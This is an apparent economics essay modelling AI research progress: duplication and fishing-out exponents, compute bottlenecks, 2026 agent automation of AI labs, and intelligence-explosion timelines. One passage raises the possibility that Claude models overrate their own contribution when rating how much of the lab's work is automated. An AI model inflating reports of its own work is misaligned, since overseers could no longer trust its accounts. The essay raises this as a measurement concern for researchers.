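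The main estimate assumes that selection caused the entire rise in earnings dispersion among graduates. Earnings could also have become more unequal because employers began to pay more for the same differences in ability. The supplement's sensitivity figures imply that if another cause explained a tenth of the rise among both researchers and other graduates, the estimated fall in ability would shrink by about 15 per cent, to around 45 per cent. If other causes explained half of the rise, most of the estimated fall could disappear, although the figures apply only to small changes. Ekerdt and Wu report a statistical uncertainty of only a few percentage points, but this doesn't account for causes other than selection.

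Selection can bias firm-level estimates of λ too. A single firm that receives a subsidy can hire able researchers away from its rivals, so its output rises a lot while the field's output rises little. If every firm receives the subsidy, they cannot all gain researchers this way, and they have to recruit less able people or train new ones. An estimate from the single firm would therefore overstate the effect of expanding research across the whole field.

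### Experiments with parallel AI agents

An experimenter can vary research effort directly by giving the same problem to one, ten or a thousand AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as writing and running code. The agents can all have the same abilities and start from the same code, so neither recruitment nor differences in A can explain the results.

Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, did something similar with repeated attempts at repairing software. Their model solved 15.9 per cent of the problems in a standard test with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent with 250 attempts at each, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. The number of problems solved rose 3.5-fold for a 250-fold increase in attempts, which implies an elasticity of 0.23.

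This number is a poor guide to λ for a whole field, because it depends on how hard the problems are and how many attempts the model has already made. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 1 per cent chance of success. Going from one attempt to ten raises the chance of a solution from 1 to 9.6 per cent, an elasticity of 0.98. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 raises it from 63 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, an elasticity of 0.20. Agents can solve a problem only once, so the elasticity must approach zero as attempts increase.

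A research field has many problems, so its managers can assign extra agents to different ones. If there are 100 problems of this difficulty, 100 agents working on one each will solve one problem on average, and 1,000 agents working ten to a problem will solve 9.6. The elasticity for the field is then 0.98, compared with 0.20 if all the agents worked on the same problem.

Other features of such tests could make the elasticity too high. Automated tests identify which of the 250 repairs is correct, but a research group with 250 promising results has to check which are real, and that may take more work than producing them. Solutions may also overlap, so that two changes that each make a program 10 per cent faster achieve little more together than either does alone, if both remove the same delay. Copies of one model are also likely to try similar approaches, so a thousand copies could duplicate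 more work than a thousand people with different training.

A better experiment would give groups of 10, 30 and 100 agents the same piece of software, the same amount of time and a free choice of what to improve. The experimenter would measure the total efficiency gain from each group's combined work instead of the number of tasks completed. For example, if the gains were 4, 7 and 12 per cent, λ would be about 0.5. The experimenter would also have to decide whether to give larger groups more computing power for experiments, since the elasticity with fixed computing power differs from the elasticity when it grows with the group.

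The same experiment could estimate β separately, which few other methods can do. The experimenter would choose both effort and technology, so the two would no longer move together. To estimate β, the experimenter would start 30 agents from a later version of the software, say one twice as efficient, and compare their progress with that of 30 agents who started from the earlier version. If the gain fell from 7 to 5 per cent, β would be log(7/5) / log 2, or about 0.5.

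The agents' training data could bias this comparison. If the model was trained on text about the improvements between the two versions, agents starting from the earlier one can reproduce known discoveries. They would then progress unusually fast, and the estimate of β would be too high. Using private software, or changes made after the model's training ended, would reduce the problem.

The length of the experiment also limits what it can show. Over a weekend, agents may run out of independent ideas because each new test has to wait for the previous one. Over a year, the same number of agents could pursue longer lines of work and learn from more results, so λ could be higher. An estimate from groups of 10 to 100 agents is also weak evidence about λ for a million. If λ is above zero, the equation sets no maximum rate of progress as agents are added, but some experiments must happen in sequence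 however many agents are available.

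## When compute is a second research input

AI researchers test ideas by training trial models, which takes up much of a lab's computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Hiring more researchers doesn't automatically give a lab more chips, so an idea production function for AI software needs at least two inputs, researchers and experiment compute, and the second adds another unknown exponent.

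### Three exponents and one equation

Suppose that research input combines labour, L, and experiment compute, C, in the Cobb-Douglas form, which multiplies the inputs after raising each to a fixed power:

I = L^α C^(1−α)

Substituting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = θ × L^(λα) × C^(λ(1−α)) × A^(−β)

The labour exponent, α, lies between 0 and 1. Doubling both labour and compute doubles the combined input, I, and multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, as before. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 2^(λα). An experiment that varies only labour therefore estimates the product p = λα, the effective labour elasticity, and cannot separate λ from α. Varying only compute gives λ(1−α). Adding the two results gives λ, and dividing p by λ gives α, so estimating both exponents requires varying both inputs.

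Estimates of λ from head counts are ambiguous for the same reason. If laboratories bought new equipment in proportion to their new staff, the estimate is close to λ. If the equipment stayed the same, it is closer to p.

Steady growth is even less informative than it was with one input. If labour, compute and software grow at constant rates g_L, g_C and g, the adjustment equation requires

λ(α g_L + (1−α) g_C) = β g

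The single equation now has three unknowns, α, λ and β. It no longer determines even the ratio r, because research input grows at a weighted average of the growth rates of labour and compute, and the weight is unknown. If labour and compute grow equally fast, the weight makes no difference and the equation still determines r.

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year, AI chips about 3.3-fold, and the efficiency of training algorithms about threefold. If staff doubled each year, r would be 1.58 with α at 1, 1.07 with α at one third, and 0.92 with α near zero. The long-run effect of adding researchers alone varies much more with α. Permanently doubling their number eventually multiplies A by 2^(αr), which triples A with α at 1, raises it by 28 per cent with α at one third, and barely changes it with α near zero. In their own calibration,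 Cunningham and colleagues assume staff, compute and software all triple every year, which makes r equal 1 whatever α is.

If a lab minimises its costs, α equals labour's share of its research spending, because the lab adds researchers and chips until the last dollar spent on each contributes equally to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training leading models went to researchers' salaries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the exponent on cognitive labour at 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of American research and development spending. That figure covers research of all kinds, most of which needs far less computing power than AI research does.

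The method overstates α if labs cannot buy as many chips as they want at the going price, since the last dollar spent on chips would then produce more research than the last dollar spent on salaries. It also gives no information about λ, because the way a lab divides its budget doesn't depend on how much progress the whole budget produces.

### Duplication or scarce compute

Suppose two labs each double their researchers while keeping their compute fixed, and the growth rate of their software rises by 23 per cent. Both have a p of 0.3. In the first lab, λ is 0.375 and α is 0.8, so the response is weak mainly because researchers duplicate one another's work. In the second, λ is 1 and α is 0.3, so duplication does not rise, but the new researchers have to share the existing experiment budget.

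Suppose also that in both labs, staff doubles, compute rises 3.3-fold and software efficiency triples every year. The steady-growth equation then requires a β of 0.27 in the crowded lab and 0.95 in the chip-starved one.

| | Crowded lab | Chip-starved lab |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rise in growth, twice the researchers | 23% | 23% |
| Immediate rise in growth, twice the compute | 5% | 62% |
| Immediate rise in growth, twice both | 30% | 100% |
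| Long-run gain in A, twice the researchers | 2.16 | 1.24 |
| Long-run gain in A, twice the compute | 1.21 | 1.67 |

Adding compute would distinguish the two labs immediately, while adding researchers would do so only slowly, as the gain faded in the chip-starved lab and persisted in the crowded one. The gain would persist in the crowded lab because inputs have a weak effect there, so its steady past growth is consistent only with weak fishing out. A manager who wanted quick results from hiring would expect the same from both labs, but after a few years that expectation would be badly wrong for one of them.

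Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs run this test by giving teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to cut the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The third answer helps test the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the separate effects multiply, so growth factors of 1.23 and 1.62 imply a factor of 2 for the combined change. If managers expected much more than a factor of 2 from doubling both, labour and compute would depend on each other more strongly than the Cobb-Douglas form allows.

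### Other degrees of substitution

A more general form, with a constant elasticity of substitution, allows for this:

I = (s L^ρ + (1−s) C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight s lies between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily labs can replace one input with the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising lab raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ equals 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

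Labour's exponent is no longer constant. If labour and compute are complements, the exponent shrinks as labour becomes abundant, and p shrinks with it. The table shows how many times larger I becomes when a lab adds labour but no compute, if labour starts at a third of research spending.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
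| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 174 | no limit |

The growth rate rises by these factors to the power λ. With σ at 0.7 and λ at 0.5, for example, unlimited labour could raise growth by only about 60 per cent. Duplication alone creates no such ceiling. If progress levels off as a lab keeps adding agents, limited compute is therefore a likelier cause than a low λ, although research steps that must happen in order could have the same effect.

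Small experiments would not reveal any of this. With 10 per cent more labour, I rises by 3.3 per cent if σ is 2.58 and by 3.2 per cent if it is 0.7. A lab could measure p accurately this way and still not know what a thousandfold increase would do.

### Estimates from four AI labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The 27 observations each cover one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu assumed that labs minimise costs, and regressed the log of compute per employee on the log of the wage relative to the rental price of compute. The coefficient is their estimate of σ, and the method uses no measure of software progress. They allowed for permanent differences between firms and assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025.

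The regression put σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. Researchers working on larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu then tried a second specification, in which the second input is the number of experiments a lab could run near the scale of its largest models. They calculated this as research compute divided by training compute, which adds training compute to the regression, and σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

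The two specifications can give different values of σ for the same events. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to staff, and a lab responds by using six times as much of it per employee. If the input is raw compute, σ is about 2.6. But if the lab's largest model also needs six times as much compute to train, the number of large experiments per employee stays the same, while the cost of each one triples relative to wages. If the input is large experiments, σ is therefore zero.

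Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version uses better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

The data for the experiments version have a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no annual figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on a press report of that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so the ratio of experiments to staff changes only when staff numbers change, and the regression contains no case of a lab choosing to run more or fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute changed over time. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year,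 the estimate would not be affected, because the constant in the regression would absorb the error.

| Version of the data | σ, raw compute | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
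| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Standard errors are in brackets. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every version, which is true for the experiments column but not quite for raw compute. There, σ is slightly below 1 with a different calculation of compute prices, and less than one standard error above 1 from 2020 onwards. Since 1 is the boundary between substitutes and complements, the finding of strong substitution depends on the early years and on one way of calculating compute prices.

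A larger sample of the same kind might not help much. Relative wages, training compute and compute per employee all rose together in these years, so this regression has the same collinearity problem as the regressions for λ and β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven other economists, calls the pair's findings inconclusive.

### Research capital in the American economy

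Labs outside AI also need equipment, and data for the American economy cover a much longer period. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated the country's stock of research capital from 1968 to 2019 by adding up past investment and subtracting 15 per cent a year for depreciation. They used patent applications to measure new ideas. They estimated the production function together with an equation for how research income divides between capital and labour, so that they could use prices as well as quantities to estimate σ.

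Their preferred estimates of σ are 0.76 and 0.79, both significantly below 1. They got 0.60 to 0.61 in the best-fitting versions that measure ideas by total factor productivity, and 0.5 to 0.8 when they counted highly cited patents instead. On this evidence, research equipment and researchers are moderate complements.

The estimates depend on an assumption about how productivity changes. Without one, data on quantities and prices cannot show whether labs use more capital per researcher because capital has become cheaper or because it has become more or less productive. Growiec and colleagues tried several assumptions, and the simpler ones gave values of σ from 0.74 to 2.53. They prefer to assume that the productivity of research labour grows at a constant rate while that of capital moves in long swings, because this fits the data far better.

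Growiec and colleagues conclude that researchers lack the capital they need to find ideas, and that ideas have not become harder to find. This is an alternative explanation for some of what Bloom and colleagues attribute to fishing out, because omitting a scarce input from the equation can make β look too large. But measured research capital grew by 3.4 per cent a year and research labour by 2.1 per cent. Capital was the scarcer input only after Growiec and colleagues adjusted both for their estimated productivity. Their main equation also models the number of new patents, not the percentage growth of the patent stock. Patent applications per researcher rose by 1.1 per cent a year, but applications per researcher as a share of patents in force fell by 1.3 per cent a year, as expected if β is positive. The equation assumes that doubling both inputs doubles the number of new patents, so it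 cannot estimate λ.

If applied to AI research, the σ of 0.7 to 0.8 would fall between Whitfill and Wu's two results, but research capital in this study includes buildings and instruments as well as computers. The effect of σ also depends on capital's share of research spending. With these values, unlimited labour would raise research input 13- to 81-fold in an economy where capital accounts for a third of that spending, compared with the 2.6- to 5.1-fold limit shown earlier for compute at two thirds.

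### The automation of AI labs in 2025 and 2026

A sudden rise in research labour could identify p if experiment compute stayed on its previous path. Such a rise may have happened in 2026, when AI agents took over much of the work inside AI labs. An estimate of p from this period would be valuable. In a research note, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in models of AI self-improvement.

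The way labs work changed abruptly. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports Anthropic's finding that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any given time. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

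Progress did not accelerate as abruptly. In September, Anthropic said its pace had not undergone a sustained doubling. According to Globaia's summary of a later METR assessment, dated 5 November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

Calculating p from either finding requires knowing how much effective research labour increased. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work at no cost and people moved to the other 74 per cent, labour on the remaining tasks would rise 1.35-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a figure of roughly 4 times from Anthropic's staff.

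| Increase in effective labour | Rise in growth if p = 0.3 | Rise in growth if p = 0.6 | p if growth doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | 9% | 20% | 2.3 |
| 2-fold | 23% | 52% | 1.0 |
| 4-fold | 52% | 130% | 0.5 |

If growth less than doubled, the last column gives upper limits for p. A limit of 0.5 would be informative, but a limit of 2.3 rules out no value that anyone considers plausible. So the September finding is compatible with both a strong and a weak response to labour. Even the November estimate, taken at face value, is consistent with any p from 0.5 to more than 2.

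Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to estimate how much productivity rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold rise in productivity is about 9 per cent a point. In their model, acceleration sustains itself only if the rise is at least 15 per cent a point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that total research output rises by less than labour productivity does. If the gain applied only to labour and α were one third, research input would have risen just 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent a point.

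The measure of automation is also Anthropic's own. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. If Claude models tend to overrate their own contribution, both steps will share the error. The index also depends on a threshold. A task that needs slightly less supervision can move from "collaborates" to "leads", so the share of work that Claude leads can jump from 1 to 26 per cent even if the labour saved rises gradually.

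Adding agents also differs from adding researchers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. If agents quickly use up the easy improvements and then stall, an estimate of p from their first months would be too high for later months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a related distinction, between AI that supplies more labour per unit of compute and AI that can do a wider range of tasks. When tasks are complements, the tasks that only people can do limit the gain from running more copies of a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports one such limit at Anthropic, where human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code.

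Delays could hide a real effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies the length of the development cycle as a limit on how fast improvements can build on one another. Work that agents did in August may not affect benchmark scores until a lab has trained and tested a new model. According to Globaia, METR's figure for Anthropic was higher than the company's mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. But if an economist waits, fishing out shrinks the effect, as it did after the doublings of effort described earlier. If software efficiency normally triples every year, half a year at double speed would make it about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. A β of 0.95 would then cut growth by about 40 per cent.

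Compute changed too. OpenAI reported, in a statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If that compute came from the experiment budget, labs added labour while cutting experiment compute. Suppose that effective labour doubles but agents take a tenth of the experiment compute. Growth would rise by 22 per cent in the crowded lab and by only 14 per cent in the chip-starved one, although p is 0.3 in both. Extra compute can also make software progress look faster than it is. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that an apparent acceleration in one measure might reflect an unusually large and temporary rise in training compute, which improves a model without improving its software. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*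 mentions a pause in training at OpenAI. Such pauses slow progress for reasons unrelated to the productivity of research.

Labs use more agents because the agents have improved. Willison's best guess is that OpenAI's spending jumped in late July when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If research labour rises because software improves, L and A move together, and their effects are as hard to separate as they were under steady growth. A lab could avoid this by giving a new model to a random half of its teams a few weeks early while holding every team's experiment compute fixed. The difference in progress between the two halves, compared with an estimate of how many hours of human work the model had replaced, would give p. Giving some teams extra compute in the same weeks would separate λ from α.

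## What the split changes when AI does the research

Suppose AI systems take over all research on AI software. Better software then increases research labour, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or more capable ones. Research effort now rises because technology improves, rather than through a separate source such as hiring.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what this feedback loop would do if the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Extra labour tends to speed up progress, but progress also tends to slow as the easy improvements run out. In the idea production function, r determines which effect is stronger, but the speed of progress also depends on λ.

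### The condition for acceleration

Let research labour equal kA, where k is a constant, and set α to 1, which leaves out experiment compute. Putting kA in place of I gives

growth rate of A = θk^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, progress speeds up only if r exceeds 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches the same equation by writing AI labour as compute multiplied by software efficiency.

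Steady past growth is enough to settle this question, because it reveals r. Eth and Davidson concluded that software efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which puts r above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but in two of them the 90 per cent range extends below 1.

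The assumption that labour is proportional to A matters as much as the estimate of r. It holds if A measures how efficiently a lab can run its AI systems, because doubling A lets the lab run twice as many copies. But existing estimates of r for AI mostly use training efficiency, and a lab can use gains in training efficiency to train more capable systems instead of running more of them. Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes the related criticism that models based on Jones's equation combine both kinds of improvement in a single efficiency unit.

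If labour instead rises as A^q, acceleration requires qr > 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a simulation study by the research organisation Forethought, guesses that a doubling of training efficiency is as useful as two doublings of the number of copies if the lab uses it to train more capable models. That would make q equal to 2, so an r above 0.5 would be enough. The study also estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts running costs two- to fourfold. If only running costs count, q is between 0.5 and 1 and the threshold for r is between 1 and 2, so an r of 1.2 could fall on either side of it. The calculations below set q to 1.

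### The initial jump and the doublings that follow

When AI systems replace human researchers, labour rises by a factor m while A is still at its old level, so the growth rate immediately rises by a factor of m^λ. The value of m could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that AI agents use about half a million on a research task lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas leading labs employ thousands of people. The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do.

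After the jump, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Because β equals λ/r, the exponent can also be written as λ(1/r − 1). So r decides whether doublings get shorter or longer, and for a given r, λ decides how quickly they do so. The time needed for n doublings is

t = (1 − 2^(−n(λ−β))) ÷ ((λ−β) × g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate just after the jump.

Suppose A grows at 24 per cent a year today and automation multiplies labour by 100, a cautious estimate. At today's rate, A would take 29 years to double ten times, which would make it about 1,000 times as large.

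| | Growth multiplied by | First doubling | Each doubling time relative to the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2, λ = 0.9 | 63 | 16 days | 90% | 0.28 years |
| r = 1.2, λ = 0.3 | 4 | 8.6 months | 97% | 6.1 years |
| r = 0.8, λ = 0.9 | 63 | 18 days | 117% | 1.1 years |
| r = 0.8, λ = 0.3 | 4 | 8.9 months | 105% | 9.5 years |

The rows with an r of 1.2 use the exponents of the two economists in the earlier example. They agreed about every year of steady growth, but their times here differ by a factor of more than 20. Changing r from 1.2 to 0.8 makes much less difference, multiplying the time by about 4 if λ is 0.9 and by about 1.6 if λ is 0.3.

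A field where progress is slowing can even stay ahead of one where it is speeding up for years. With r at 0.8 and λ at 0.9, ten doublings take about a fifth as long as they do with r at 1.2 and λ at 0.3. The accelerating field overtakes the other only after nearly twelve years, when A in both is about 15 million times its starting level.

This result depends on the initial jump. Without one, the same decelerating field would need 70 years for ten doublings and the accelerating field 24. The two take equally long if automation multiplies labour by about 6, and with any larger jump the decelerating field finishes first. The parameter r is therefore more useful for predicting whether progress will accelerate, while λ is more useful for predicting how much will happen in the next few years.

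Chan and colleagues give an example in which software efficiency starts by doubling every 4.5 months, today's pace. They average the central estimates for the three areas of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. With the same r, the same speed-up would take 32 months if λ were 0.7 and six years if λ were 0.3.

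Their 17-month figure covers only the acceleration, not the initial jump. If automation multiplied labour by 100, growth would become at least ten times faster on the first day if λ is 0.5 or more. A λ of 1.40 would make it about 630 times faster, which is a reason to doubt that such a high value applies to a sudden increase in labour.

### More copies or faster thinking

An AI workforce can grow by adding copies or by making each copy think faster. λ describes the loss from working in parallel, so it applies only to adding copies. A researcher who thinks twice as fast can finish one task, learn from the result and start the next in the time the first task used to take. If everything in a lab ran s times as fast, a year's progress would take 1/s years and the growth rate would rise by a factor of s. Multiplying the number of copies by n raises the growth rate by a factor of only n^λ.

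Forethought makes this distinction when it estimates the initial jump. It supposes that each human researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast. With λ at 0.6 and experiment compute given half the weight in research input, the extra copies make progress 2.8 times faster and the higher speed makes it 5.5 times faster, which multiply to about 15. If the whole 900-fold increase in labour came from copies, progress would be only 7.7 times faster.

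The split between copies and speed matters most when λ is low. Suppose the 100-fold increase in the table came from ten times as many researchers thinking ten times as fast.

| | Ten doublings, 100 times the copies | Ten doublings, 10 times the copies at 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2, λ = 0.9 | 0.28 years | 0.23 years |
| r = 1.2, λ = 0.3 | 6.1 years | 1.2 years |
| r = 0.8, λ = 0.9 | 1.1 years | 0.88 years |
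| r = 0.8, λ = 0.3 | 9.5 years | 1.9 years |

These figures assume that all later gains in efficiency go into copies. If they went into speed instead, growth would be proportional to A^(1−β), and progress would accelerate whenever β was below 1. The ratio r alone would then no longer determine whether progress accelerates. With r at 0.8 and λ at 0.3, β is 0.375, so progress would slow down if the gains went into copies but accelerate if they went into speed. Ten doublings would take 9.5 years in the first case and 1.7 years in the second. With r at 0.8 and λ at 0.9, β is 1.125, and progress would slow down either way.

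When λ is low, a little extra speed can reverse the direction. With r at 0.8 and λ at 0.3, 8 per cent more speed and 86 per cent more copies in each doubling of labour is enough. Forethought quotes an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute, which combines chips and software, might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and also more capable. Leaving capability aside, that is about 12 per cent more speed for each doubling of labour.

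Ord describes an older model, by Ray Solomonoff, in which all the gains go into speed. AIs do the research that keeps computer speeds doubling, and each doubling makes them think twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In the notation used here, this model has β equal to zero.

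Real labs would gain less from faster thinking, because researchers also wait for experiments. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast can plan the next run sooner, but the current one still takes just as long, so work that depends on such runs would gain much less than a factor of s.

### Whether λ carries over from people to AI

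Most of the evidence on λ is about human researchers, but AI systems could duplicate one another's work either more or less than people do. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives reasons for both possibilities.

Copies of one model share the same biases, so they are likely to try similar approaches, which would make λ lower for AI than for people. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. He considers the lack of diversity a severe limitation today, but thinks that labs could eventually overcome it by training copies differently, and that AI teams might become more diverse than human ones.

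On the other hand, AI researchers may be easier to coordinate. A new copy can start with everything an existing copy knows, so it doesn't need years of education or an introduction to the project. Copies can also share code and experiment logs that all of them can read. Forethought adds that they might exchange their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, which could carry much more information than language. It guesses that better coordination could bring a three- to tenfold gain in efficiency.

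As with duplication among people, these arguments affect λ only if their effect changes with team size. If AI teams of every size achieve twice as much as human teams of the same size, θ doubles and λ stays the same. But if the advantage is twofold for 100 researchers and fourfold for 10,000, λ is 0.15 higher. Easier onboarding looks more like a change in θ. Shared biases look more like a change in λ, because the thousandth copy of a model is less likely to produce a new idea than the second. If so, λ could be lower for AI even though AI teams do more work overall.

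A change in λ also changes r. If β stays the same,

r for AI = r for people × (λ for AI ÷ λ for people)

With r at 1.2 for human researchers, progress would slow after automation if λ were more than a sixth lower for AI than for people. With r at 0.8, it would speed up if λ were more than a quarter higher. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about λ, so even an exact estimate of r from human research would not settle whether automated research accelerates.

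Experiments with groups of AI agents could measure λ for AI, but a forecaster would still need to know λ for people, or β. Suppose λ for AI turns out to be 0.5 and r for people was 1.2. If λ for people was 0.4, r for AI is 1.5 and progress accelerates. If λ for people was 0.9, r for AI is 0.67 and progress slows down. Steady growth in the past is consistent with both cases, so separating λ from β now matters for predicting whether progress will accelerate or slow down, as well as how fast it will be.

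The formula assumes that automation leaves β unchanged. That is reasonable for the part of β that reflects the loss of easy discoveries, because a discovery can't be made again, whether a person or an AI made it first. But β also reflects how much old ideas help new research. An AI system that can draw on every published paper might benefit more from old ideas than a person does, which would lower β and raise r.

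Forecasters who vary λ should hold r fixed if they are uncertain about λ's past value, but should hold β fixed if λ changes because AI systems replace people. Forethought draws r and λα independently in its simulations, so a higher λα implies a higher β. It argues that the best evidence is about r, and that any pair of exponents has to match that evidence. This argument is sound for uncertainty about the past, but the past value of r gives no reason for β to change when AI changes λ.

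Trammell's main objection is that λ cannot stay constant as the number of researchers grows without limit. In the standard equation, any positive λ lets a large enough workforce make progress arbitrarily fast. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, and some of this has to happen in sequence. He therefore proposes that only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools, such as simulators for testing designs or software for coordinating teams of agents, raise that limit.

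In his model, the usual conclusions hold if this limit rises at least as fast as research input. If it rises more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but later, or growth may settle at a higher constant rate. In a simplified version, if the useful number of researchers rises by γ per cent whenever A rises by 1 per cent, and λ still applies to those researchers, growth is proportional to A^(λγ−β). Progress then accelerates only if γ is above 1/r, which is 0.83 when r is 1.2.

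The limit would also reduce the initial jump. If a lab could usefully employ only ten times today's research labour, a 100-fold increase would make growth 8 times faster with λ at 0.9, instead of 63 times. Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to raise the limit considerably, but only once. He suggests looking for the limit with the kind of agent experiment described earlier. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how easily the limit rises.

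Existing data provide little evidence about any of this because, as Chan and colleagues point out, economists have tested these equations against growth of a few per cent a year.

### Ceilings and infinite solutions

When r is above 1, A reaches infinity in the equation after 1/((λ−β)g₀) years. In the table's examples with r at 1.2, this takes 5.3 months if λ is 0.9 and 21 years if λ is 0.3. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects A to become infinite in reality. He compares the equation to exponential models of population growth, which can fit well for a long time before crowding matters. The equation can still be useful if A rises by several orders of magnitude before some limit takes effect.

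One limit is how efficient software can become. Forethought estimates that when AI first fully automates research, software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below its efficiency ceiling. Much of this range is guesswork, based partly on how efficiently people learn and how far AI might improve on that. In Forethought's simulations, r falls by a constant amount with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, progress stops accelerating after a sixth of those doublings, when efficiency has risen 10- to 460-fold.

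The ceiling therefore removes the infinite solutions without greatly changing the first ten doublings. If it is 11 orders of magnitude away, ten doublings with r starting at 1.2 take 0.33 years instead of 0.28 when λ is 0.9, and 6.5 years instead of 6.1 when λ is 0.3. A nearby ceiling would make it less important whether r starts above or below 1. If A can rise only a million-fold, the accelerating field with λ at 0.3 never overtakes the decelerating field with λ at 0.9. Without a ceiling, it would do so after A had risen about 15 million-fold.

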